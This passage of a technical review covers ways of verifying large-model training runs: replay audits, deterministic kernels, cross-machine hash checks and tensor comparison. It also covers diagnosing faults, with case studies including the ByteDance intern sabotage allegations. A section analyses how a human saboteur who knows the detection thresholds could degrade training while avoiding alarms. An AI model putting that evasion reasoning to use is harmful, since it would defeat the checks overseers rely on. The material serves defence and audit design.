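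When checkpoints are far apart, replaying the steps between them can take up most of an audit's compute. If a run saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, checking a random step requires replaying about 50 steps on average. Checking 300 random steps in an 81,000-step run could therefore require replaying about 15,000 steps, or 19% of the training. The auditor can also check the other replayed steps, which raises the chance of finding a discrepancy.

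Xia, Xu and Wang tested the procedure while fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps. They falsified one reported loss, falsified one reported update size and skipped one update. The auditor drew ten random steps and rejected the eighth, where the update size was zero in the log but 0.085 in the replay. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. The random sample had not reached the other two alterations, but the team confirmed with separate replays that the method detects them.

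They also tried to use telemetry to choose which steps to replay. Their system ranked steps by how unusual the change in loss and the update size were, then drew most of its sample from the top 15%. In a run of 200 steps with five altered, uniform random sampling needs 74 samples for a 90% chance of picking an altered step. The ranking reduced this to 19 when the alteration was a quadrupled learning rate. When the alteration was a skipped update, the top 15% contained only one of the 15 altered steps across three runs, and in two of those runs the ranking raised the necessary sample to 92. The team calculated these sample sizes from the positions of the altered steps, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A dishonest company could also smooth the telemetry it reports. Choosing steps uniformly at random is therefore the safer default.

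### What exact repetition costs

Replay requires deterministic kernels, which return the same result every time they run on the same machine. In *ReplayAudit*, these kernels made training steps 13% to 77% slower, with the largest slowdown for the smaller model and the longest inputs. Recording hashes and checkpoints added less than 1%. *ReplayAudit* replayed 2,100 training steps of models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every bit matched. However, the auditor needed the same software and the same type of processor as the original run.

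In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of determinism from reproducibility, which means getting the same bits on different hardware. They used RepOps to train a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, and anyone can replay any of its training steps on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary CPU.

For this to work, all hardware has to follow the same rules. A chip can calculate $a\times b+c$ as one operation and round once, or as two operations and round twice, so RepOps always uses two. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other hardware do the same. It also calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so splitting the work differently doesn't change the result.

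The auditor's single machine does the work of each of the cluster's 48 GPUs in turn and adds up their gradients in the order the cluster used. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, one of the cluster's GPUs would take about 15 minutes to replay one step. They suggest that many volunteers each check a few steps.

The slowdown is much larger than the 60% in *Verde*. On the full cluster, training with RepOps ran at about a fifth of the speed of a well-optimized PyTorch version, with RepOps using 8-bit integers and PyTorch using 16-bit numbers. When both used 16-bit numbers on a single group of eight GPUs, RepOps was 12 times slower. The stronger baseline and newer GPUs may explain much of the difference from *Verde*'s figure. A company would hardly accept a fivefold slowdown for its largest run, but it might accept a slowdown of 13%.

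An auditor could avoid much of this overhead by accepting small differences in the weights instead of requiring identical bits. Xia, Xu and Wang object that a dishonest company could then stay within the tolerance at every step and let the small shifts add up.

### Machines that check one another

Large training jobs already contain copies of the model that can serve as references. In data parallelism, groups of machines hold the same weights and process different text. *SCOUT* uses these copies to search for faulty hardware. Between training steps, it sends one machine's input and random state to the corresponding machines in the other groups. All of these machines, including the first, recompute the same layer on that data, and each calculates a 64-bit hash of its result. A machine whose hash differs from the one shared by a strict majority is the suspect. With only two machines, the comparison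 can reveal a fault but not which machine caused it.

Recomputing one layer costs roughly $1/N$ of a training step in a model with $N$ layers. If the system tries $V$ different inputs every $I$ steps, the overhead is about

$$\frac{V}{IN}$$

With three inputs, a check every 20 steps and 50 layers, the overhead is 0.3%. The overhead is low because the check covers only one layer in 50 at one step in 20, or 0.1% of the layer computations, so it would probably miss a single error. It is better suited to recurring faults. If a defective machine gets 1% of its layer computations wrong, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding an error, and they take 6,000 steps.

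Such checks run under the conditions of the real job, so they can catch defects that appear only with particular inputs. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a machine whose defect had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, because the numbers inside those models were smaller. Hash checks during training also caught software bugs, such as copies of the model that no longer matched. BLOOM had a similar bug, which comparing hashes could have exposed almost immediately.

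A majority vote can also expose someone who tampered with a few machines. But if every machine runs the same altered code, they all return the same wrong answer, and the vote doesn't detect the tampering.

### Comparing tensors with a simple program

To find a fault in code that every machine shares, an investigator needs a second program that does the same job. *TTrace*, a debugging system by Jiang and colleagues, uses a simple, single-processor version of the training program. Much of the difficulty in training code comes from dividing the work among processors, so the simple version is less likely to contain mistakes.

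The system gives both programs the same starting weights and data, runs each for one step and compares their tensors, the arrays of numbers that pass between the parts of the model. These include each layer's output, the gradients and the updated weights. In the distributed program, a tensor may be in pieces on several processors. Users therefore have to describe how the program divides each tensor, and the system puts the pieces back together. It measures the difference between a reference tensor $A$ and the corresponding tensor $B$ as

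$$\frac{\lVert A-B\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

Two correct programs still produce slightly different tensors because they round differently, so the comparison needs a threshold. Jiang and colleagues set one by running the simple program twice, the second time with a random change to the input about as large as a rounding error. The differences between the two runs' tensors indicate how much the model magnifies rounding errors at each layer. A much larger difference between the simple program's tensors and the distributed program's points to a bug.

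This works only if layers don't magnify small errors too much. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the expected error in a layer's output grows at most in proportion to the number of layers. For the gradients of layer $l$ in a model with $L$ layers, the bound is proportional to

$$C^{\,L+1-l}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the relative rounding error of the number format and $C$ is a constant close to 1. How close matters a great deal. Over 126 layers, a $C$ of 1.01 multiplies the error by 3.5, while a $C$ of 1.1 would multiply it by more than 160,000. In the team's measurements with up to 128 layers, rounding errors stayed near $\varepsilon$, and the errors from two real bugs were about 100 times as large. The method also worked with 8-bit numbers.

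One of those bugs made the distributed program look up the wrong vectors for some tokens. This is the bug that took 4,000 steps to open a 3% gap in the loss, and the tensor comparison found it in one step and 54 seconds. The error was large in the first few layers, but later layers greatly reduced it, which helps explain why the gap in the loss grew so slowly.

To locate a bug, the system replaces the input to every part of the model with the same values in both programs. An error in one part then can't spread to the next, so only the faulty part's output still differs between the two programs.

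Jiang and colleagues reproduced 11 known bugs in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, and a related NVIDIA library, and *TTrace* detected all of them. Testing different ways of dividing the work in the latest versions revealed three new bugs, which NVIDIA confirmed. These three are better evidence that the method finds unnoticed faults, because the known bugs came from public reports and somebody had already noticed their effects.

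The simple program has to fit on one processor, so engineers usually test a smaller model than the one they plan to train. They could miss a fault that appears only at full size or late in training. The comparison also does not test the training data or reveal a badly chosen learning rate that both programs use.

A tolerance also lets small errors through. In the 16-bit format that most of these tests used, rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. Such a comparison would therefore probably not have detected the biased rounding that Qiu and Yao traced in GPT-2, where the error in one sum was 0.3%.

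Simpler checks also need a tolerance. An engineer can check a matrix product $WX$ by adding up the rows of $W$, multiplying the resulting row by $X$, and comparing the answer with the sum of the rows of $WX$. The two are equal in exact arithmetic, but *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) points out that rounding makes them differ even on perfect hardware.

### Exactness and independence

A bit-exact replay confirms that the recorded software produced the recorded weights, but not that the software was correct. Donaghy and colleagues encountered such a software error while developing their fully replayable model. After about 116 billion tokens, the gradient norm began to rise slowly. The team found that its 8-bit attention program returned gradients of exactly zero for the queries, and that another set of weights had been growing to compensate. A replay with the same library would have reproduced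 those zeros on any hardware and matched the original run exactly.

Argonne had a similar fault in one version of its software, which stored the main copy of the weights in a 16-bit format. The weights of the normalization layers, which keep signals at a steady size, start at 1.0. The next larger number in that format is about 0.008 away, while a typical update was about 0.000016. Every update was therefore lost to rounding, and all 25 arrays of these weights were still exactly 1.0 at step 17,400. Foreman and colleagues report that the loss looked reasonable while accuracy on a test of elementary science stayed at the level of random guessing. A 50-step test would have passed every time if its reference values had come from the same version of the software.

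Independent software can reveal such faults, but its results won't match the original run bit for bit, and the unavoidable gap can be large. Donaghy's team also trained its model with ordinary PyTorch in a 16-bit format, using the same design, recipe and data order. The losses slowly diverged, and after 400 billion tokens they differed by about 0.2 nats. By the OpenEuroLLM formula, removing more than nine tenths of the training tokens would change the loss by a similar amount. The team attributes the gap to the number formats. An investigator who accepted that explanation without testing it could overlook almost any fault in the 8-bit version.

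Specifying the rounding so precisely that separately written programs must agree would reduce this conflict. RepOps partly achieves this, since its versions for NVIDIA, Apple and ordinary processors can be checked against one another. Comparing them would expose a fault in one manufacturer's chips or compiler, but not a mistake in the shared design. The library is also proprietary, so auditors depend on its maker, Gensyn. Xia, Xu and Wang mention another approach, a program called Hawkeye that exactly reproduces NVIDIA GPUs' matrix multiplications on a CPU. Independent software like this could check the ordinary fast kernels without a tolerance for rounding differences, though matrix multiplication is only one part of a training step.

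Until such tools cover a whole training step, engineers can compare each new version of the code with a simple independent program, then replay randomly chosen steps to confirm that the run used the approved version. The comparison needs a tolerance, so code with a small enough bias could be approved, and every replay of that code would then match the run.

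## Tracing an alarm to its cause

A bug, a failing machine, bad data or a hostile colleague can all make a run depart from its reference in the same way, so the deviation alone doesn't identify the cause. Telling these causes apart takes further tests and, if a person may be responsible, records unrelated to the model.

### From the alarm to the fault

It makes sense to check the measurement first, because that takes only minutes. Argonne's software once logged a loss at a twelfth of its true value while the model trained normally. Recalculating the loss of a few checkpoints with separate software would expose a mistake like that.

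If the deviation is real, the investigator needs to know when it began. Suppose the loss jumps by $\delta$ above a known reference, and batch noise makes it vary by $\sigma_b$ from step to step. If the noise is independent between steps, the 95% confidence interval for the date of the jump extends about

$$11\left(\frac{\sigma_b}{\delta}\right)^2$$

steps either side of the best estimate. With batch noise of 0.05 nats, that is 275 steps for a jump of 0.01 nats and 1,100 steps for a jump of 0.005. A gap that opens gradually is harder to date.

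The investigator then looks for restarts, code changes and replaced machines within that interval. A busy run may well have one there by coincidence. At ten seconds per step, the ByteDance job with 28 runs in ten days restarted about every 3,200 steps. If restarts were evenly spaced, the interval for the larger jump would contain one by chance about 17% of the time, and the interval for the smaller jump about 69%. A matching restart is therefore worth investigating but doesn't establish the cause. In the Celerity run, the team still had to vary the batch size before it found the faulty kernel.

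The next step is to rerun the affected segment from a checkpoint saved before the anomaly began, first unchanged and then with a single change in each run. The logs and installed software are worth copying first, since a restart can erase both.

| What changes in the repeat | Likely cause if the fault disappears |
|---|---|
| Nothing | An intermittent fault, or a condition that nobody recorded |
| The machines | Defective hardware, or software installed on those machines |
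| The installed software, rebuilt from trusted copies | A damaged or altered installation |
| The training code, set back to an older version | A recent code change |
| The data | Particular documents, or the program that loads them |

Moving a job to new machines often means reinstalling its software too, so if the problem disappears after the move, the cause could have been either a defective chip or an altered file.

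If the older code works, repeatedly halving the list of later changes finds the responsible one quickly. Six tests are enough for the 46 merges that Argonne made in seven weeks. This assumes every test is conclusive, but a test can miss an intermittent fault. If a fault occurs on average once in 1,000 steps, a team needs about 3,000 steps without it to be reasonably confident in a repair.

Finally, the team restarts training from before the onset with the suspected cause removed. If the new curve follows the reference, the diagnosis was probably right. The team has to repeat all the training since the onset, so a fault that began at 60% of a run and was found at 90% means repeating 30% of the run.

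### Evidence of intent

A loss curve cannot show intent, because the same wrong calculation gives the same curve whether someone made it by mistake or on purpose. The code history is more useful because it can show who made a change, whether anyone reviewed it and whether it had a plausible purpose. Access logs show who was on a machine before the fault appeared.

Where a fault recurs is another clue to its cause. Accidental faults tend to recur on a particular machine, in a software version or with a kind of data, while sabotage may recur in the work of one person or project. Large jobs use more machines and so fail more often, so a fair comparison counts failures per GPU-hour. If two projects use equal GPU-hours and all of ten failures hit the one under suspicion, random hardware faults would produce that result about once in 1,000 cases. But a bug in the project's own code would produce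 it every time. Running the same code in a freshly built installation helps distinguish such a bug from tampering.

### ByteDance, 2024

ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research project's models. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that ByteDance called rumours of 8,000 affected GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", and said that its large models were unaffected. In a November notice, the company said that the interference took place in June and July and that the intern was frustrated over how resources were allocated. *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training* (Xu, 2024) reports that the company sued the former intern for 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000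 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

The court rejected the demands for damages and an apology but ordered the intern, Tian Keyu, to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, found that it also stripped him of his wages, the same site reports in *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

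On a podcast that month, Tian said he had stopped or stalled another intern's programs about five times in roughly ten days because that intern was shutting down colleagues' jobs. He said he was wrong to do this, but denied poisoning any model or touching anyone else's experiments. He also denied ever blaming someone else, but a ByteDance insider quoted in 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) says he did so repeatedly.

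*田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, compares the other accounts with a statement from former colleagues that describes much larger interference. The colleagues allege that it lasted from March to the end of July and affected two projects, an image generator called LlamaGen and a video generator called Goku. The first anomaly, in LlamaGen, went away when a researcher downloaded a fresh copy of one component, and nobody established why. Goku's training later stopped every day or two, then could hardly run for two or three hours, and then had frequent loss spikes. At the worst point, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns monitoring it around the clock.

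According to the statement, a team member noticed strange code in one machine's data-loading software on 30 July. Login records showed that only the owner and Tian had used the machine. Tian said he had wanted to study the code, and the team dropped the matter for lack of further evidence. The next day, another colleague found many suspicious programs in Tian's personal directory, and the team compared them with the anomalies of the previous months.

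No court has upheld these wider allegations. Nobody has published loss curves or other telemetry from the affected runs, so it is unknown how large the deviations were or whether a better statistical test would have found them sooner. If the colleagues' account is accurate, finding the cause was harder than detecting the problem, because everyone could see that Goku's training was failing but they spent months looking for an ordinary fault. According to 凤凰网科技, when only a few of many machines fail, and only some of the time, a team struggles to tell whether the cause is hardware, data, settings or code.

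The colleagues also allege that Tian attended the debugging meetings and adjusted his methods in response to what he heard. An undated open letter from his accusers, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, adds that the altered files were inside containers (packaged software installations), which the team's version control did not track. If so, a clean code history would not have ruled out tampering. Comparing the hash of every installed file with that of a trusted copy could have revealed such changes even if nobody suspected tampering.

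Open destruction is much easier to trace. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes an engineer at another company in Beijing who issued a command to delete a department's models and training data in September 2024. Operations staff noticed, traced the command to his computer and stopped it after about 17 hours. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison.

### The summation bug in GPT-4.5

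In an April 2025 company video about training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's engineers described an accidental fault that was nearly as hard to trace. Several problems with different symptoms were unresolved at once, and the team voted on the most likely cause. The true cause got the fewest votes, according to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's notes on the discussion. It was a bug in torch.sum, a function that adds numbers in PyTorch, the public software library that much of AI training depends on.

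According to a column on the project by TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, the function accessed the wrong place in memory, but only with certain data and in a rarely used part of its code. The engineers saw an occasional crash, perhaps once in a hundred or a thousand steps, which they said would have been very easy to dismiss. The bug was active from early in the run until about 40% of the way through. An engineer found it by reading the code and realising that OpenAI's run reached a branch that most programs never use. Fixing it resolved several problems that had seemed unrelated.

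Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes the result as silent correctness failures, but the crashes were not silent, and OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much the bug affected the model's loss. The case is better evidence about diagnosis than about detection. The team thought a sum in a widely used library was an unlikely cause. For the same reason, a team would be less likely to suspect a trusted component that someone had altered on purpose. The faulty line was in PyTorch's public code, where other users had the same bug, so an accident is by far the more likely explanation.

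### The gradient-accumulation error

An error in widely used fine-tuning software survived even longer, although anyone could have seen it in the loss. When a batch doesn't fit in a processor's memory, the software splits it into microbatches and adds up their gradients before it updates the weights. This is gradient accumulation, and it should give the same update as processing the whole batch at once. If microbatch $k$ has $n_k$ tokens with a total surprise of $S_k$, the correct loss over $K$ microbatches is

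$$L = \frac{\sum_k S_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

Several libraries instead calculated

$$L' = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

The libraries' formula gives the correct loss only if every microbatch has the same number of tokens, or if the average loss does not vary with length. If one microbatch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 3 nats, and another has 900 tokens with an average of 2, the correct loss is 2.1 nats, but the formula gives 2.5. Each token in the short microbatch also has nine times as much influence on the gradient as a token in the long one.

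A user reported the problem in 2021, but it drew wide attention only in October 2024, after the newsletter writer Benjamin Marie found that training with gradient accumulation gave a higher loss than training with full batches. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, explained the cause, and Hugging Face began to correct its library within days. The error lasted at least three years because users compared their runs with other runs that had the same error. It mostly did not affect pretraining, because developers usually pack pretraining text into sequences of equal length.

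Marie compared two settings that should have given the same result. Such a test needs no clean reference run and can reveal a fault that every run shares. The higher logged loss did not by itself measure the harm, because the formula distorted both the training and the logged value. To measure the harm alone, an investigator would train one model with each formula and calculate both validation losses with the correct one.

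### A saboteur who knows the thresholds

No one has shown that any of these faults came from a person who kept each deviation below a known statistical threshold. Such a person can usually avoid an alarm, but only by limiting the damage to whatever the test measures. The minimum detectable effect is therefore a rough cap on that damage. A saboteur who wants to be fairly safe has to stay well below it, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects a rise in loss of one standard deviation, measured across honest runs, 26% of the time.

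In a run of $10^{25}$ operations, a saboteur could still waste about 12% of the compute while staying below a minimum detectable effect of 0.005 nats. Tests of training speed have a separate detection limit, so the saboteur could also slow the run by a percent or two.

Small reductions in efficiency can also add up over many runs. Suppose someone influences ten successive changes to a training recipe so that each lowers its efficiency by 3%. The final recipe is then 26% less efficient, since $0.97^{10}\approx0.74$. But having more runs also makes the degradation easier to detect. In the small OpenEuroLLM model, losing 3% of the tokens raises the loss by about 0.0027 nats, which is one standard deviation. If an investigator knows the average loss of honest runs for each recipe, they can measure each run's gap from that average. Averaging the gaps from ten runs reduces the noise by a factor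 of $\sqrt{10}$ and raises the chance of detection from 26% to 94%. Few teams are likely to know these averages, because they would need repeated honest runs of every recipe.

An alarm threshold does not limit how much a saboteur can degrade behavior that no test measures. A saboteur who knows the evaluation suite can look for a skill outside it, and lowering the threshold would not help detect damage to that skill.

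Secret or randomly chosen checks make it harder for a saboteur to place the damage where nobody will look. They don't reduce the variation between honest runs, so the minimum detectable effect stays the same. Suppose a team divides its validation text into 200 slices and can examine only 20 a week. If it always examines the same 20, a saboteur can safely target the other 180. If it draws 20 at random each week, any given slice has a 90% chance of being examined at least once within 22 weeks.

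Random selection is more robust than secrecy because a saboteur who knows the procedure still can't predict the next draw. In ReplayAudit, the auditor picks the steps to replay only after the company has committed to its records, so the selection can't leak in advance. A secret set of questions stops being useful once a saboteur sees it, and a saboteur inside the company may be among the people who discuss the results. If the ByteDance colleagues are right about the debugging meetings, the team should have restricted access to its findings as well as its tests.

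### What false alarms cost

Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains sabotage, and a test catches 80% of such runs with a 5% false-alarm rate. Among 1,000 runs, it gives on average about 50 false alarms and 0.8 true ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. If an independent second test also catches 80% of sabotaged runs but wrongly flags only 1% of honest ones, about 56% of the runs flagged by both tests contain sabotage. That probability is high enough to justify examining access logs, but far too low to justify accusing anyone.

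Stopping a run also wastes compute. In a 100-day run, pausing 10,000 GPUs for one day loses 240,000 GPU-hours, as much as sabotage that wastes 1% of the compute. Unless the evidence suggests that the weights are being damaged, it is usually better to keep training, save extra checkpoints and repeat the suspicious segment on other machines.

A team that never has false alarms has probably set its thresholds too high. One of OpenAI's engineers estimated that when the GPT-4.5 run looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time, and added that a lower figure would mean the team wasn't looking closely enough.
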